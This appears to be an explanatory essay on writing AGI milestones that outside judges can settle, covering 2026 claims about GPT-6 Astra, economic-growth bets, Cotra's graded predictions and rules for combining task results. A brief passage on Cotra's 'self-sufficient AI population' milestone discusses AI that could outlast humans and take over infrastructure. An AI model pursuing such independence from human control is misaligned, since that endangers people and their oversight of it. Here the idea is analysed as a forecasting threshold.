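# Designing yes-or-no AGI milestones that independent judges can verify

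## Why people want a yes-or-no test for AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of tasks, but no exact definition is generally accepted. An AGI milestone avoids this problem because it is narrower. It specifies a capability and a date, so judges only have to decide whether some AI system had that capability by then. People have written such milestones into bets, forecasting questions and at least one very large commercial contract, but writing one that an outsider can settle is harder than it looks.

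In September 2026 two prominent executives said that AGI had arrived, without citing a milestone. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he told reporters he thought OpenAI had reached AGI, but left readers to decide for themselves. Huxiu, a Chinese business and technology site, reports in *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) that when asked whether this was a formal announcement, Brockman replied that the term no longer had any bearing on OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a mission-level or spiritual concept. Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips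 that OpenAI trained Astra on, wrote on X, "AGI has arrived".

*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published on 10 September by the AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on the subject, says that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. That is slightly too strong for Brockman, who was using OpenAI's own phrase, systems "generally smarter than humans", according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). But the phrase leaves a lot undefined. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, which humans, smarter at what, and with what tools and memory. Brockman was even vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before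 the launch. He called AGI "this blurry thing" and said the model to cross most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next.

In March, Huang used a definition of AGI from the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had asked him when an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang said "I think it's now" and added that Fridman hadn't required the company to stay that valuable, as Kahn (2026) recounts in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* The September post didn't mention that benchmark, as Roytburg (2026) noted in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

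Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry's claims, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes this reply but disagrees with him. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had already objected, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, to treating strong scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules, used to compare systems) as evidence of general intelligence. Marcus wanted to see Astra try the ten tasks in a bet he had made with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. A Physics Forums thread, *On Progress Toward AGI*, quotes him as saying that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet managed any of them.

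The AGI Society compared Astra's public results with the tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. Its main independent evidence was ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments in which the player gets no instructions and must work out the goal by acting. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reported that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness (the software that gives a model inputs, memory and tools during a test) and 99.9 per cent with another. OpenAI's own figures ranged from 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench to 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

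The Society's table also had gaps. It begins with Alan Turing's imitation game, the oldest test in the field, and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to originate something its designers can't explain by how they designed it. For both, the column of Astra results holds only "prior GPT evidence", with nothing from Astra itself. The Society added that other proposed dimensions of general intelligence had not been directly evaluated on Astra either. An untried test isn't evidence in either direction, but anyone who said yes in September was extrapolating from the tests that somebody had happened to run.

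The Society also warned against crediting one system with another's work. During the same few days, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a stronger internal model had produced the solution and that Astra had formalised and checked it.

Since then, no company appears to have made a more formal declaration, and no test has won general acceptance. The argument was still under way on 8 October, when Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that independent researchers attributed Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation.

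### Four kinds of definition

The term AGI began as a name for a goal. Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student, used it in a 1997 paper that almost nobody noticed. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with it again in the early 2000s for a book Ben Goertzel and others were preparing on machines that could do more than one narrow job. Goertzel's definition included a "reasonable degree" of self-understanding and the ability to solve "a variety of complex problems", and Kahn asks how much is reasonable and which problems count. People have since tried to answer in roughly four ways.

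The oldest approach is to name tasks the machine must do. In Turing's game of 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected machines that would soon "grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke". The coffee test, often credited to Steve Wozniak of Apple, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Both examples appear in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* Task tests are easy to picture and watch, but they can produce a false pass, a yes for a system that lacks the capability. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman passed a live Turing test competition though it had hardly any other human mental skills.

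Nobody has yet shown that Astra passes the Marcus–Brundage tasks. Forrester objects that several of them require superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond that of humans. The objection has some force, because one of the tasks, as Roytburg mentions, is to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which most well-educated adults couldn't do either.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI in terms of economic substitution, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Fridman's billion-dollar company is also an economic test, as is the $100 billion in profits that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly wrote into a contract. Money is easier to measure than intelligence, but it depends on much more than the machine. What counts as economically valuable varies with wages, regulation and labour markets, as Johnson told Information Age, so a change in the economy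 could determine whether a model passes.

Profits are a worse test. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that competition could make the AI companies resemble Uber and Lyft, which earn money but are less profitable than Google or Apple. A company in that position might own a system that does most paid work and still miss the profit target, which would be a false fail (a no for a system that has the capability). The analyst Gil Luria called the billion-dollar company "a hypothetical" until somebody builds one that way.

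Another approach, drawn from psychology, is to measure a system against a profile of human mental abilities. In March 2026, Legg and other Google DeepMind researchers proposed testing AI systems on ten faculties, including perception, memory, learning, attention and social cognition. They would compare each system with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education, and according to Kahn, it would have to match the median person on all ten. A team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had published a similar scheme in 2025, with the "well-educated adult" as a higher bar. That scheme gives results as a percentage, and GPT-5 scored 57%.

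DeepMind's standard requires all ten faculties, so a model with one weak faculty fails. Astra's weak faculty may well be memory. Huxiu describes the model inventing its own notation to get through unfamiliar environments, then discarding it and carrying nothing over to the next task. Astra would probably fail the standard for that reason alone, though this is an inference from its behaviour, not a test score.

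François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, argues for measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, regardless of what it already knows. Astra does better by this standard than by other definitions of AGI. On 96 per cent of ARC-AGI-3 levels, it needed fewer actions than the median human in ARC Prize's baseline. Even so, ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that the benchmark covers only a very specific part of intelligence. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, would measure efficiency differently. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that a truly intelligent system should not need to devour the entire Internet. Even people who define AGI by efficiency can therefore reach different verdicts on Astra, because it needs fewer moves in a game than the typical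 person but was trained on far more text than a person reads.

Part of the disagreement is over whether AGI must do tasks well or only do many kinds of them. Musser contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. If breadth is enough, AGI had already arrived by 2023, when Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced it.

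Forrester also says yes, and has better grounds than Huang because it published its definition in August 2025, before it assessed Astra. The definition required software to learn for itself, collaborate and build tools. Forrester's analysts found that Astra clearly built tools, learned within a single session and collaborated only a little, and they called the result AGI that is "just barely competent". But Forrester applied its own criteria, and its summary of them gives no pass marks, so another reader could conclude from the same evidence that Astra is not AGI.

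As long as people set different bars for AGI, they will disagree about any system that clears some but not others, and they could go on disagreeing for years. Huxiu counts six representative evaluations with six different conclusions, and treats the dispute as proof that AGI hasn't arrived, arguing that a real arrival would have ended it. That seems wrong, because only a system that cleared everyone's bar would end the dispute.

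### Who needs a yes or a no

Many people think it isn't worth asking whether a system is AGI, yes or no. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and says that people at the company talk much more about a continuous ramp. Brockman told Fortune (2026) that AGI had come in bits and pieces, though he had once predicted one big moment. Walsh suspects that there will never be a single test because AGI is supposed to be general. Halperin would rather watch real interest rates, which, as a rule of thumb, rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of economic growth. Astra hardly moved them. If ability rises gradually and unevenly, any single cut-off loses information, and a researcher who wants to understand a model is better off with the whole set of scores.

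Even someone who thinks the word "AGI" is mostly hype can want a test for it. In early 2026, *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, a New Year letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called AGI "a term of hype" and proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" for checking claims of AGI.

People want a yes-or-no test when they have to act on the answer. In a bet like Marcus and Brundage's, the answer decides where the money goes. Forecasters also need a clear outcome to score their predictions. A common measure, the Brier score, is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't; lower is better. Someone who gave a milestone a 30 per cent chance scores 0.49 if it is reached and 0.09 if it isn't. Without an agreed verdict, there is no value for o, so the score can't be calculated.

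Parties to a contract need to know when a right begins or ends. Microsoft's 2019 deal with OpenAI covered only pre-AGI models, so its scope depended on what counted as AGI. The companies have since replaced the AGI trigger with a fixed term.

A regulator also needs a yes-or-no test when a legal duty, such as submitting a model for outside testing, is supposed to start at some level of capability. No regulator certifies AGI, according to The Next Web, but OpenAI's own safety rules show how a narrower threshold can work. Under those rules, a model counts as "critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios reports that OpenAI concluded Astra might reach that level and slowed the release to add safety testing. The company was judging its own product, which is a serious weakness, but it used a stated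 capability as the threshold and acted on its conclusion.

### The parts of a milestone

These people need a question that somebody can answer, whether or not they know what AGI really is. A sentence describing a capability isn't enough. In the coffee test, for example, the claim is that a machine can make coffee in a home it has never seen. To turn this claim into a test, its author has to specify the number of homes and attempts, the time allowed, and whether an engineer may stand by with a remote control. The evidence might be uncut video, witnesses in the kitchen, or both. Judges then have to examine the evidence and answer yes or no, and a panel of judges needs a rule for counting votes.

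The test also needs a deadline. Without one, a "no" is never final, because the machine might still pass later. Somebody will object to the verdict, perhaps because the engineer steered the arm for ten seconds, so the author should state in advance who will hear objections and what they may change. The written rules for what evidence makes the answer yes or no are called the resolution criteria.

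The coffee test uses a kitchen, but most AI milestones use a benchmark, and developers may have already seen its tasks. The usual remedy is a hidden test set, which the organisers keep from developers and the public. The coffee test needs similar secrecy because a team that learns the kitchen's address beforehand can build a copy and practise in it.

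## What makes a milestone decidable

A milestone is decidable if competent judges with the same evidence would give the same verdict. Phrasing it as a yes-or-no question is easy but not enough, because such a question can still be impossible to settle.

A milestone is binary if it has exactly two outcomes. It is falsifiable if some possible evidence would make the answer no, and independently verifiable if outsiders can obtain the evidence the resolution criteria require. A milestone can have any one of these properties without the others.

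A milestone can be binary, falsifiable or independently verifiable without having the other two properties. "Some laboratory will one day build AGI in secret" is binary because it either happens or doesn't. But without a deadline, no evidence could ever make the answer no, and the secrecy prevents outsiders from confirming a yes. Suppose a company rates an unreleased model low, medium or high for its ability to do research unaided. A string of failed projects would rule out "high", so the rating is falsifiable, but it has three possible outcomes and only the company sees the projects. A public leaderboard with no pass mark is independently verifiable because anyone can rerun the tests, but no score counts as a yes or a no.

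A decidable milestone also needs a standard that all judges would apply in the same way. The milestone "an AI system will publish a good novel online by the end of 2027" lacks one. It has two outcomes, the answer is no if no novels appear by the deadline, and anyone can read the candidates, but two critics could read the same book and disagree about whether it is good.

### Five criteria for a definition

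*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) proposes five criteria for judging whether a definition of AGI can settle a public dispute. A definition gets a low, partial or high mark on each criterion. The marks are not added up, and a separate audit covers who controls the definition. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than humans. This definition gets a partial mark on all five criteria.

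| Criterion | What earns a high mark | Why the Charter gets a partial mark |
|---|---|---|
| Operationalizability | A test or threshold whose result other people can reproduce | Performance at work is measurable in principle, but the Charter doesn't say which occupations count or whether the system must be in actual use |
| Generality | A range of domains set in advance, or tasks for which the system had no preparation | "Most" work implies breadth, but somebody has to choose the occupations when applying the definition |
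| Explicitness on autonomy | A statement of whether the system must act on its own, with conditions a judge can check | "Highly autonomous" comes with no condition to check |
| Reference standard | A precise group or level for the system to match | The standard is a human worker, of no stated skill, quality or cost |
| Procedural stability | A threshold set in advance, with a record of changes that apply only to later results | Nothing records how the list of occupations should change as work changes |

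Under the autonomy criterion, a definition can get a high mark either by requiring a system to set its own goals or by clearly accepting good answers to prompts. It gets a low mark only if it doesn't address autonomy, because a judge then can't tell whether prompted performance counts.

A vague reference standard such as "a well-educated adult" can give opposite results depending on which tasks are tested. Many people have claimed that AI systems are AGI because they outperform such an adult at many tasks. That can be true if the person making the claim chooses the tasks. But Aguilera Briones finds that the systems of 2024 and 2025 fail when they have to match the adult across a full range of mental abilities.

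Stability is the easiest criterion to neglect. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*, Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set March 2028 as the target for a fully autonomous AI researcher and said they would "define what that means" at that point. That milestone has a date but no resolution criteria. Benchmarks can have a milder version of this problem. Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles rate highly on three of the criteria but only partially meet the stability criterion, because the second version was much harder than the first and their scores aren't comparable.

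Aguilera Briones, the framework's only author, chose the definitions, wrote the scoring rules and gave all the marks, and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other raters would agree. Some probably would disagree. Under the rules, a definition gets "partial" on autonomy if a reader has to infer its position. The Charter states its position outright and lacks only a condition to check, so it fits neither "partial" nor "high". A stricter rater could also give the Charter a low mark for stability because it has no record of changes. The criteria are therefore more useful as a list of things to fix than as a measurement.

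### A bet that is easy to settle

In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet that US economic growth would become explosive by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho took the other side. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, under which the fast-growth side staked $60,000 against $240,000. At those odds, betting on fast growth breaks even on average if its probability is 20 per cent. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll but calls the disagreement genuine.

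The fast-growth side wins if real GDP per person (economic output per person, adjusted for inflation) is at least 15 per cent above its previous peak in any quarter up to the end of 2033. The previous peak is the highest value in any quarter up to a year earlier. If G(Q) is GDP per person in quarter Q, the condition is

G(Q) ≥ 1.15 × the maximum of G(s) over all quarters s ≤ Q − 4.

The figures come from a single named series that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes. Measuring from the peak prevents a recovery from counting as a boom. If GDP per person fell from 100 to 90 and then rose to 104 over the following year, it would be up almost 16 per cent on the year but only 4 per cent above the peak. The parties also agreed to count only humans in the population, in case official statistics one day include AI systems.

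BEA publishes several estimates for each quarter as more data come in, so the parties had to say which one counts. The bet normally settles as soon as any release shows growth of 15 per cent or more, but if a release shows between 14.5 and 15.5 per cent, the parties use BEA's third estimate for that quarter. Later revisions can't reopen a settled bet.

These rules can give odd results. Suppose the first estimate for the last quarter of 2033 is 14.4 per cent and the third is 15.2. The fast-growth side loses, because 14.4 is outside the band and the bet ends with that first estimate. With the same two figures for a quarter in 2030, that side would win, because the bet would still be running when the third estimate came out. But in both cases everyone can work out who gets paid, which matters more for a bet than having the best estimate of growth.

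Under the terms, a neutral arbiter decides if BEA abandons the series or the parties dispute the result, but the parties haven't chosen an arbiter yet.

The bet is easy to decide because it depends on economic growth, which AI might increase and which a statistical agency already measures for other reasons. But it doesn't test any AI capability. The winning condition doesn't require AI to cause the growth, so a boom from another source would also meet it. AI could also become very capable without the condition being met, perhaps because companies adopt AI slowly.

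GDP can also miss technological progress that people are already enjoying. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, explains that real consumption growth is an average of the growth rates of different goods, weighted by how much people spend on each. Suppose an economy produces only food, and output grows at 5 per cent a year. If somebody then invents string quartets, whose supply grows at 1 per cent a year, and they come to take up half of spending, measured growth falls to 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3 per cent. Yet people have as much food as they would have had anyway, and music as well. Trammell thinks general-purpose robots that can build more of themselves could bring an explosion in prosperity without one in GDP, or the reverse.

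Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* gives the terms of a bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders that resolves yes if either gross world product or world energy consumption exceeds 130 per cent of its previous yearly peak by 2043. Using two measures makes the bet less likely to miss a real transformation, but it also adds a way for the bet to resolve yes without one.

### Ten predictions, graded early

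Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to write milestones about capabilities themselves. In August 2026 she graded ten predictions she had made in January and published the results in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026). The predictions covered game play, logistics, video, game design and mathematics, with one easier and one harder task in each area. She had given AI about an 80 per cent chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year, and about a 20 per cent chance of doing each harder one. Two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, helped her grade the predictions.

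Some verdicts were easy. One task was to solve the hardest problem in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and several AI systems had got perfect scores on the whole exam in July. Another was to organise a wedding for 100 guests, which no AI had done. Cotra reasoned that this would be lucrative and that she would have heard about the first one.

The prediction about planning a children's birthday party for about 20 guests was harder to judge. The AI would have to find a date, send invitations, track replies, and order food and decorations within a budget. Each part seemed within reach of current models, but there was no public record of a model doing the whole job. Fable thought one probably had without anyone documenting it, while Sol thought probably none had. Cotra leaned towards Sol's view but marked the prediction as unclear.

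She had no public example of an AI planning a wedding or organising a party, but the lack of reports is stronger evidence that AI can't plan weddings. If it could, a company would probably be selling the service and advertising its first success. A parent who got an AI to organise a party might not tell anyone outside the family. A lack of reports is strong evidence against a capability only when somebody would have reported a success.

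The mathematics prediction was unclear for a different reason. It combined two abilities, proving a theorem and writing it up. It asked for an AI to write, from scratch, a paper that a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. By August, AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions, and formal proof checkers had verified the results. Cotra thought this was enough until people on X objected that the models couldn't explain their research well enough to write the paper on their own. She had mostly been thinking about the proof when she made the prediction, and she called it "beaten in spirit". If people had bet on it, the losing side would have had good reason to object. She could have avoided the problem by making separate predictions about the proof and the paper.

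Cotra also had to supply some rules after seeing the results. She had predicted that an AI would match or beat an ordinary ten-year-old at Pokémon or a similarly hard game. Fable finished one Pokémon game in about 50 hours, which she thought wasn't far from a child's time. But she argued that it was fairest to compare the computation used by the model and by the child's brain, which favoured the model. The January text in Planned Obsolescence doesn't specify whether to compare hours, moves or computation.

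The wording of the harder game prediction also changed. The January version required a win rate comparable to a top player's in Slay the Spire 2, a card game that wasn't out yet. The August version specifies a top player with 50 hours of practice. AI agents won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a harder setting, well below a top player under either wording. The change therefore didn't affect the verdict, but it could have if the result had been closer.

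None of this makes Cotra's forecasts bad. She called them "vibes-y" herself and was using them to test her own expectations. But independent judges must be able to settle a milestone without knowing what its author had in mind.

### Demonstrated or feasible

Anyone who writes a milestone has to choose between a claim about what has been demonstrated, such as "An AI system has organised a party like this", and a claim about what is feasible, such as "An AI system could organise one". A genuine demonstration proves feasibility, but a system may be able to do something that nobody has asked it to do.

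If a milestone requires a demonstration, whoever wants a yes has the burden of proof. If the milestone is organizing a party, for example, they must show that the party took place and provide the emails and receipts. If they have nothing to show by the deadline, the answer is no. This is simple to judge, but it gives a wrong no whenever the capability exists and nobody has tried to demonstrate it.

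If a milestone depends on feasibility, the judges need a rule for tasks that nobody has tried. If an untried task counts as a no, the milestone in effect requires a demonstration. If it counts as a yes unless doubters can disprove it, disproof is almost impossible, because after any number of failed attempts somebody can say that a better harness or a bigger budget would have worked. Cotra's answer in January was to rely on the judgement of friends who understood current AI. That is reasonable for a private forecast, but strangers have no reason to accept her friends' opinion.

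Cotra's August grades show how easily the standard can shift. She accepted that AI could probably make a simple visual novel (a choose-your-own-adventure game) from a one-paragraph prompt. Her evidence was games whose sellers said that AI had made almost everything, although she suspected that most had involved more human work than her criteria allowed. She therefore gave the visual novel credit for being feasible, while the party, which also had no documented success, stayed unclear. Fable at first thought AI had succeeded at the four-minute video, but the verdict changed when Cotra asked for specific examples and the best that the models could find were simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around.

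The best solution is to arrange an attempt. The criteria can specify the harness, the budget, the number of tries and who pays, so that judges assess what an AI did in a particular trial instead of guessing what it could do. The budget matters a lot. In January, Cotra's default was roughly the cost of paying a human for the same task. In August, she suspected that an AI might manage the party only with more setup and computing than a parent would want to pay for. A trial with a fixed budget could settle whether she was right.

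In *Position* (2023), which presents the Levels of AGI framework, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly argue that a system should qualify by performing the required tasks at the required level, whether or not anyone has deployed it. Laws, ethical concerns or public opposition could keep a capable system out of the workplace, so a milestone that counts jobs replaced would measure those obstacles as well as the system. The Charter has the same problem, because it may be hard to show that a system can do most paid work until people use it for most paid work.

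Demonstrating some capabilities would require a company to give up too much. One of Cotra's milestones for automated AI research is reached if firing all the technical staff at the leading AI company would slow progress by less than 25 per cent, a figure she calls "pretty arbitrary". No company will fire its technical staff to test this. In a later issue of Planned Obsolescence, she describes an earlier point, "adequacy", at which AI could just barely make progress in research without humans. She expects people to miss it, because nobody would hand over the work while AI was still so bad at it.

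### A milestone defined by its consequences

Cotra's most ambitious milestone goes further in this direction. In Planned Obsolescence, she proposes replacing AGI with a "self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots they depend on. The milestone is reached if the systems could keep copying themselves indefinitely after every human had died.

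One proposed milestone is AI self-sufficiency, chosen for its direct connection to the risk of human extinction. AI systems that couldn't maintain their own power supply would shut themselves down by killing everyone. Phrases such as "virtually all cognitive tasks" don't have that connection, and people interpret them in very different ways.

Cotra's milestone also depends on deployment, since AI that could run a power station doesn't count if humans still run all the power stations and the AI couldn't take over in time. She considers this an advantage. She expects companies to automate quickly once they can, and thinks that anyone who doubts this disagrees with her in an important way about the future.

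In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. They also discuss a weaker version in which some humans remain, wearing cameras and earpieces and doing whatever physical work the AI tells them to do. Cotra suggests a thousand people might be enough. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, because so many small jobs in mines, forests and crawl spaces still have to be done in person.

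The milestone exposes disagreement well but would be hard to settle. It is binary, and today the answer is plainly no, since humans still do much of the mining, building and repair. The answer could become much harder to determine later. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody knows whether the few remaining humans are replaceable. The only direct test is to remove all the humans, which would leave nobody to judge the result. A bettor would need a substitute test, such as whether a chip factory and its power supply can run for a year with nobody on site, and that would test only a small part of the original claim.

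### Drawing a line on a continuum

Many researchers would object to all of these milestones because ability increases by degrees, which makes any threshold arbitrary. Morris and colleagues want people to describe the path to AGI instead of a single endpoint. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) says the company once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump but now regards it as "just one point" in a series of steadily more useful systems. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), the DeepMind proposal, would give each system a profile showing what share of people it outperforms on each of ten mental faculties.

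No fact about intelligence determines one exact threshold, but the choice of threshold matters a great deal. Cotra notes that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple their median forecast.

Replacing one threshold with several still leaves borderline cases. In the Levels of AGI framework, a "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile. Somebody still has to decide whether a system at the 89th percentile is an Expert. The framework also doesn't specify what share of tasks a system must pass. Morris and colleagues expect the share to be very high but probably below 100 per cent. Elsewhere they say that finding tasks which people can typically do and the system can't is enough to rule it out. These can't both be strict rules,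 because a system allowed to fail a few tasks could qualify under the first and be ruled out by the second.

People also draw lines on a continuum when they have to act. The OpenAI Charter commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI, and to start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", which sets a threshold of one half on a continuous probability. A few months after publishing its March 2025 statement, OpenAI signed a deal with Microsoft under which, as The Decoder points out, a single declaration of AGI would settle questions of money and intellectual property.

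Not every payment needs a threshold. Moll and MacAskill could have agreed on a payment that rose with each extra percentage point of growth, and then no single decimal place would have mattered much. Legal duties are harder to scale this way. A regulator can set light duties for weaker models and heavier ones for stronger models, but each step needs a threshold, and a company has to know which side of it a model is on. The reply to the continuity objection is therefore stronger for legal duties than for payments.

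### Which mistake costs more

Judges near the line will sometimes be wrong, and how cautious they should be depends on what happens after the verdict. Let A be the cost of a false pass, B the cost of a false fail, and p the probability, given the evidence, that the system has the capability. Saying yes risks an expected cost of (1 − p) × A, and saying no risks p × B. Yes is the cheaper answer when

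p > A / (A + B).

Suppose a yes means that a company has to submit its model for safety testing. A false pass costs some money and delays the company by a few weeks, but a false fail could put a dangerous system on the market without any testing. If the false fail is 19 times as bad, the regulator should say yes whenever p, the probability that the milestone has been met, is above 5 per cent. Now suppose a yes permanently ends a business partner's right to use the technology. A false fail may only delay the change until better evidence arrives, while a false pass wrongly ends a valuable right and probably starts a lawsuit. If the false pass is four times as bad, the judges should wait until p is above 80 per cent. In an ordinary bet, either mistake gives the same amount of money to the wrong side, so anything above 50 per cent is a sensible standard for a yes.

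Aguilera Briones makes the same distinction without the arithmetic, saying that a definition meant to trigger protective action early can allow false positives that would be unacceptable in a public verdict on AGI. Cotra also says nobody should wait for an obviously self-sufficient AI population before adopting safety measures.

A milestone's purpose should therefore also determine whether a capability must be demonstrated or only feasible. Feasibility is the better standard for a milestone that triggers a safety duty, and the developer should have to show that the model lacks the capability. OpenAI came close to applying this standard when it slowed Astra's release because the model might have reached the company's "critical" level in cybersecurity. When a contract takes away a partner's rights once AGI is declared, the party declaring it should have to demonstrate it.

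## Combining many tasks into one verdict

Success at a single task doesn't establish general ability, because it may come from a skill that works only on that task. Even if a judge is certain that a machine made coffee in a stranger's kitchen, the judge still doesn't know whether it can wash the dishes. Similarly, Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't guarantee that it can write a good legal brief. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but not proof of AGI. He expected the model to do best where somebody can verify the answers, and to have "loads of problems" with open-ended work in the real world.

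The usual remedy is to set several tasks. The milestone then needs a rule for combining the results into one verdict, and the choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of tasks.

### All, most or an average

The strictest rule requires a pass on every task. A k-of-n rule requires a pass on at least k of n listed tasks, and an averaging rule requires a mean score above some bar. The choice of rule can change the verdict on the same results. The AGI Society collected OpenAI's figures for Astra, including 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics), 72.6 on OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer), 59.3 on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4 on AutomationBench. If the bar is 60 for both the average and each task, an averaging rule gives a yes because the mean of these five scores is 65.8, but a three-of-five rule gives a no because only two scores reach 60. Without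 FrontierMath, the mean would be 57.8 and the averaging rule would also give a no.

Averages let a system's strengths make up for its weaknesses, which is awkward when judging whether it is general. They can also hide change. Willison (2026) quotes the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gave Astra 61 on its composite Intelligence Index, the same score as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Astra far outscored earlier frontier models on ARC-AGI-3, where Forrester puts their scores at about 1 per cent.

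Requiring a pass on everything prevents this kind of compensation, but it makes a false fail much more likely. If a system passes each of n independent tasks with probability p, it passes all of them with probability pⁿ. Its probability of passing at least k is

Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tasks out of n. For ten tasks the results are:

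| Chance of passing each task | Passes all ten | Passes at least eight |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 99% |
| 90% | 35% | 93% |
| 80% | 11% | 68% |
| 70% | 3% | 38% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 17% |

Most people would consider a system capable if it were 90 per cent reliable at every task, but it would fail a rule that requires passing all ten tasks about two times in three. With twenty tasks, it would fail seven times in eight. An eight-of-ten rule would nearly always pass this system, but it would also pass one that is only 60 per cent reliable about one time in six. A k-of-n rule also ignores which tasks the system failed. If only two of the ten tasks test memory, a system with no memory can still pass the other eight and meet the threshold.

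These figures assume that the tasks are independent, so that passing one doesn't change the chance of passing the next. Real tasks rarely are. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that AI research goes well and a system can do all ten tasks, and a 20 per cent chance that it goes badly and the system has only a 50 per cent chance of passing each one. The overall chance of passing any given task is still 90 per cent, but the chance of passing all ten rises from 35 to 80 per cent, and the chance of passing at least eight falls from 93 to 81 per cent. The choice between the two rules now makes little difference, because the system tends to pass or fail the tasks together.

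A long list of tasks also shows less when the tasks are correlated. Ten tasks that all depend on careful reading give little more evidence of generality than two or three would. An author who wants evidence of generality should choose tasks that a narrow system would be unlikely to pass together.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms of the best-known k-of-n milestone for AGI, a bet that Marcus and Brundage signed on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI systems can perform at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, and Marcus then gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Both men have promised to donate their stakes whatever happens, so the winner in effect directs the whole $22,000.

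At those odds, Brundage needs a 91 per cent chance of winning to break even (20,000 ÷ 22,000). If the ten tasks were independent and equally hard, each would need about an 89 per cent chance of being achieved, a very confident estimate for a list that includes a Nobel-calibre discovery. According to a note in the bet, the odds reflect Brundage's confidence and should not be used to infer Marcus's beliefs.

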